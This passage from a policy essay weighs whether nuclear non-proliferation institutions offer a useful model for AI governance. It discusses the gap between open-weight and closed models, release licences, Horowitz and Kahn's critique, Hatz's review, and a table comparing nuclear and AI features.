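Stealing a model matters less if a similar one will soon be free to download. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. By that estimate, someone who steals a leading closed model gains about four months over someone who waits for an open-weight equivalent. The gap may be longer for some dangerous abilities, and it would widen if the main publishers of open-weight models stopped releasing them. People can also train a model on another model's answers without stealing its weights or smuggling chips.

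Nuclear history has no close equivalent to published model weights. Governments have published a great deal of nuclear science, but Urenco does not publish its latest centrifuge design, and a reader could not enrich uranium with the design file alone. Export control also does little to limit the spread of published weights. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights exempted models whose developers had already published them, so it would not have applied here even if the government had enforced it.

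A licence could cover the decision to publish a model's weights. Belfield would let a regulator withhold approval until the developer had done more tests, added safeguards or trained the model further. With open weights, testers would also have to assume users will remove the safeguards, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model. A regulator might allow an online service first, watch how people misuse it, and approve publication of the weights later. If that took six months, a four-month gap would become ten months for the developers the licence covered.

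Those ten months would have drawbacks. Outside researchers use open weights to study how models fail, hospitals and companies can run them without sending private data to a supplier, and small firms can build on them without depending on a competitor. A release licence would make all of them wait, even for models that turned out to be harmless. A high threshold would exempt most publishers, but someone else can later train an ordinary model to do something dangerous.

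An American release licence would not bind the Chinese companies that also publish open-weight models. Singh reports that developers in China already worry that Washington will restrict or ban their models. A ban could keep these models out of American businesses and off American hosting services, but someone who wanted to use one for a crime could download it from a foreign site without a smuggler's help. People who obeyed the ban would then have fewer models than everyone else.

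A release licence could still stop an American developer from being the first to release a model with a dangerous ability. The delay would matter most if no foreign developer was close behind.

### Horowitz and Kahn's objection, and Hatz's answer

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, think such differences rule out the nuclear framework for AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. In their view, enriched uranium and plutonium meet that test, and nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, rivals may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They also point out that AI is useful throughout the economy, and argue that its strategic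 value rises gradually with performance, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

Horowitz and Kahn are right about how useful AI chips are, which explains why an order for servers attracts so little suspicion. But they overstate how tightly the nuclear cartel controlled supply. Khan's network found suppliers for Libya in 13 countries, and Kemp concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge on their own. For now, AI chips come from fewer makers than the parts Khan bought. Horowitz and Kahn may be right that this will not last. If so, their argument will grow stronger with time.

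Their claim about all-or-nothing value is weaker than it looks. They cite the 2025 attacks on Iran as evidence, but Iran had no known bomb. Israel and the United States attacked it over its enriched uranium and its ability to make more, so a nuclear programme can also matter by degrees.

Horowitz and Kahn would prefer to build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. A company needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it can sell a new medicine. That approval is a licence in the sense used in nuclear law, so their case against the nuclear framework does not extend to licensing itself.

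Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ in many ways but thinks people can still learn from comparing them. In the 43 works she reviewed, authors often used nuclear history for purposes that do not require the technologies to be alike. They borrowed concepts such as deterrence, looked for policies that had failed, or cited bold proposals from the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. One warning comes from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained despite heavy security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later.

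Her method probably favours this result, because she included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth. Someone who thinks the comparison is worthless has little reason to write such a paper. Still, her main point does not depend on how many authors share it. An official can learn from the BBC China case that a tip is more useful than shipping papers, and apply that to servers, while accepting that the case does not help with a model that anyone can download.

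Horowitz and Kahn's main question is whether governments should copy nuclear institutions, while Hatz's is whether governments can learn from them. Step 4 uses nuclear history to predict what an AI licence would do, so it requires a stronger claim than Hatz's. The prediction is reliable only to the extent that AI resembles nuclear technology on each feature that shaped the nuclear outcome.

| Feature | Nuclear | AI | Effect on premise 4 |
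|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for legal standing | Utilities need a licence to earn back what they spent on a fixed plant | The largest developers also have costly sites and lawful customers; people who run a copied model may have neither | Supports it for the largest developers |
| Makers of the key goods | 6 to 59 for each listed dual-use item | One to three at many steps of chipmaking | Weakens it for now, because export control has a better starting point |
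| Lawful demand | Very few buyers for centrifuges, many for ordinary parts | Businesses all over the world want the chips | Weakens it, because large orders do not stand out |
| Tracing the goods | Uranium leaves traces; empty parts do not | Chips have serial numbers, but smugglers can move the labels | Mixed |
| Access without buying the equipment | Fuel from foreign plants, normally under safeguards | Rented computing, with few checks until November 2026 | Weakens it, because much of the spread was legal |
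| Effect of age | A 1970s centrifuge design is still dangerous | Newer chips and models soon overtake old ones | Weakens it, because the goods worth controlling keep changing |
| Stolen designs | Drawings need parts, a factory and skill | Chip designs need the same | Supports it |
| Stolen finished product | Machines and parts need a whole plant around them | Copied weights run on suitable hardware | Weakens it, but makes unlicensed spread easier |
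| Publication | No close equivalent | Open-weight models about four months behind closed ones | Weakens it most, because export control and intelligence have no shipment to stop |
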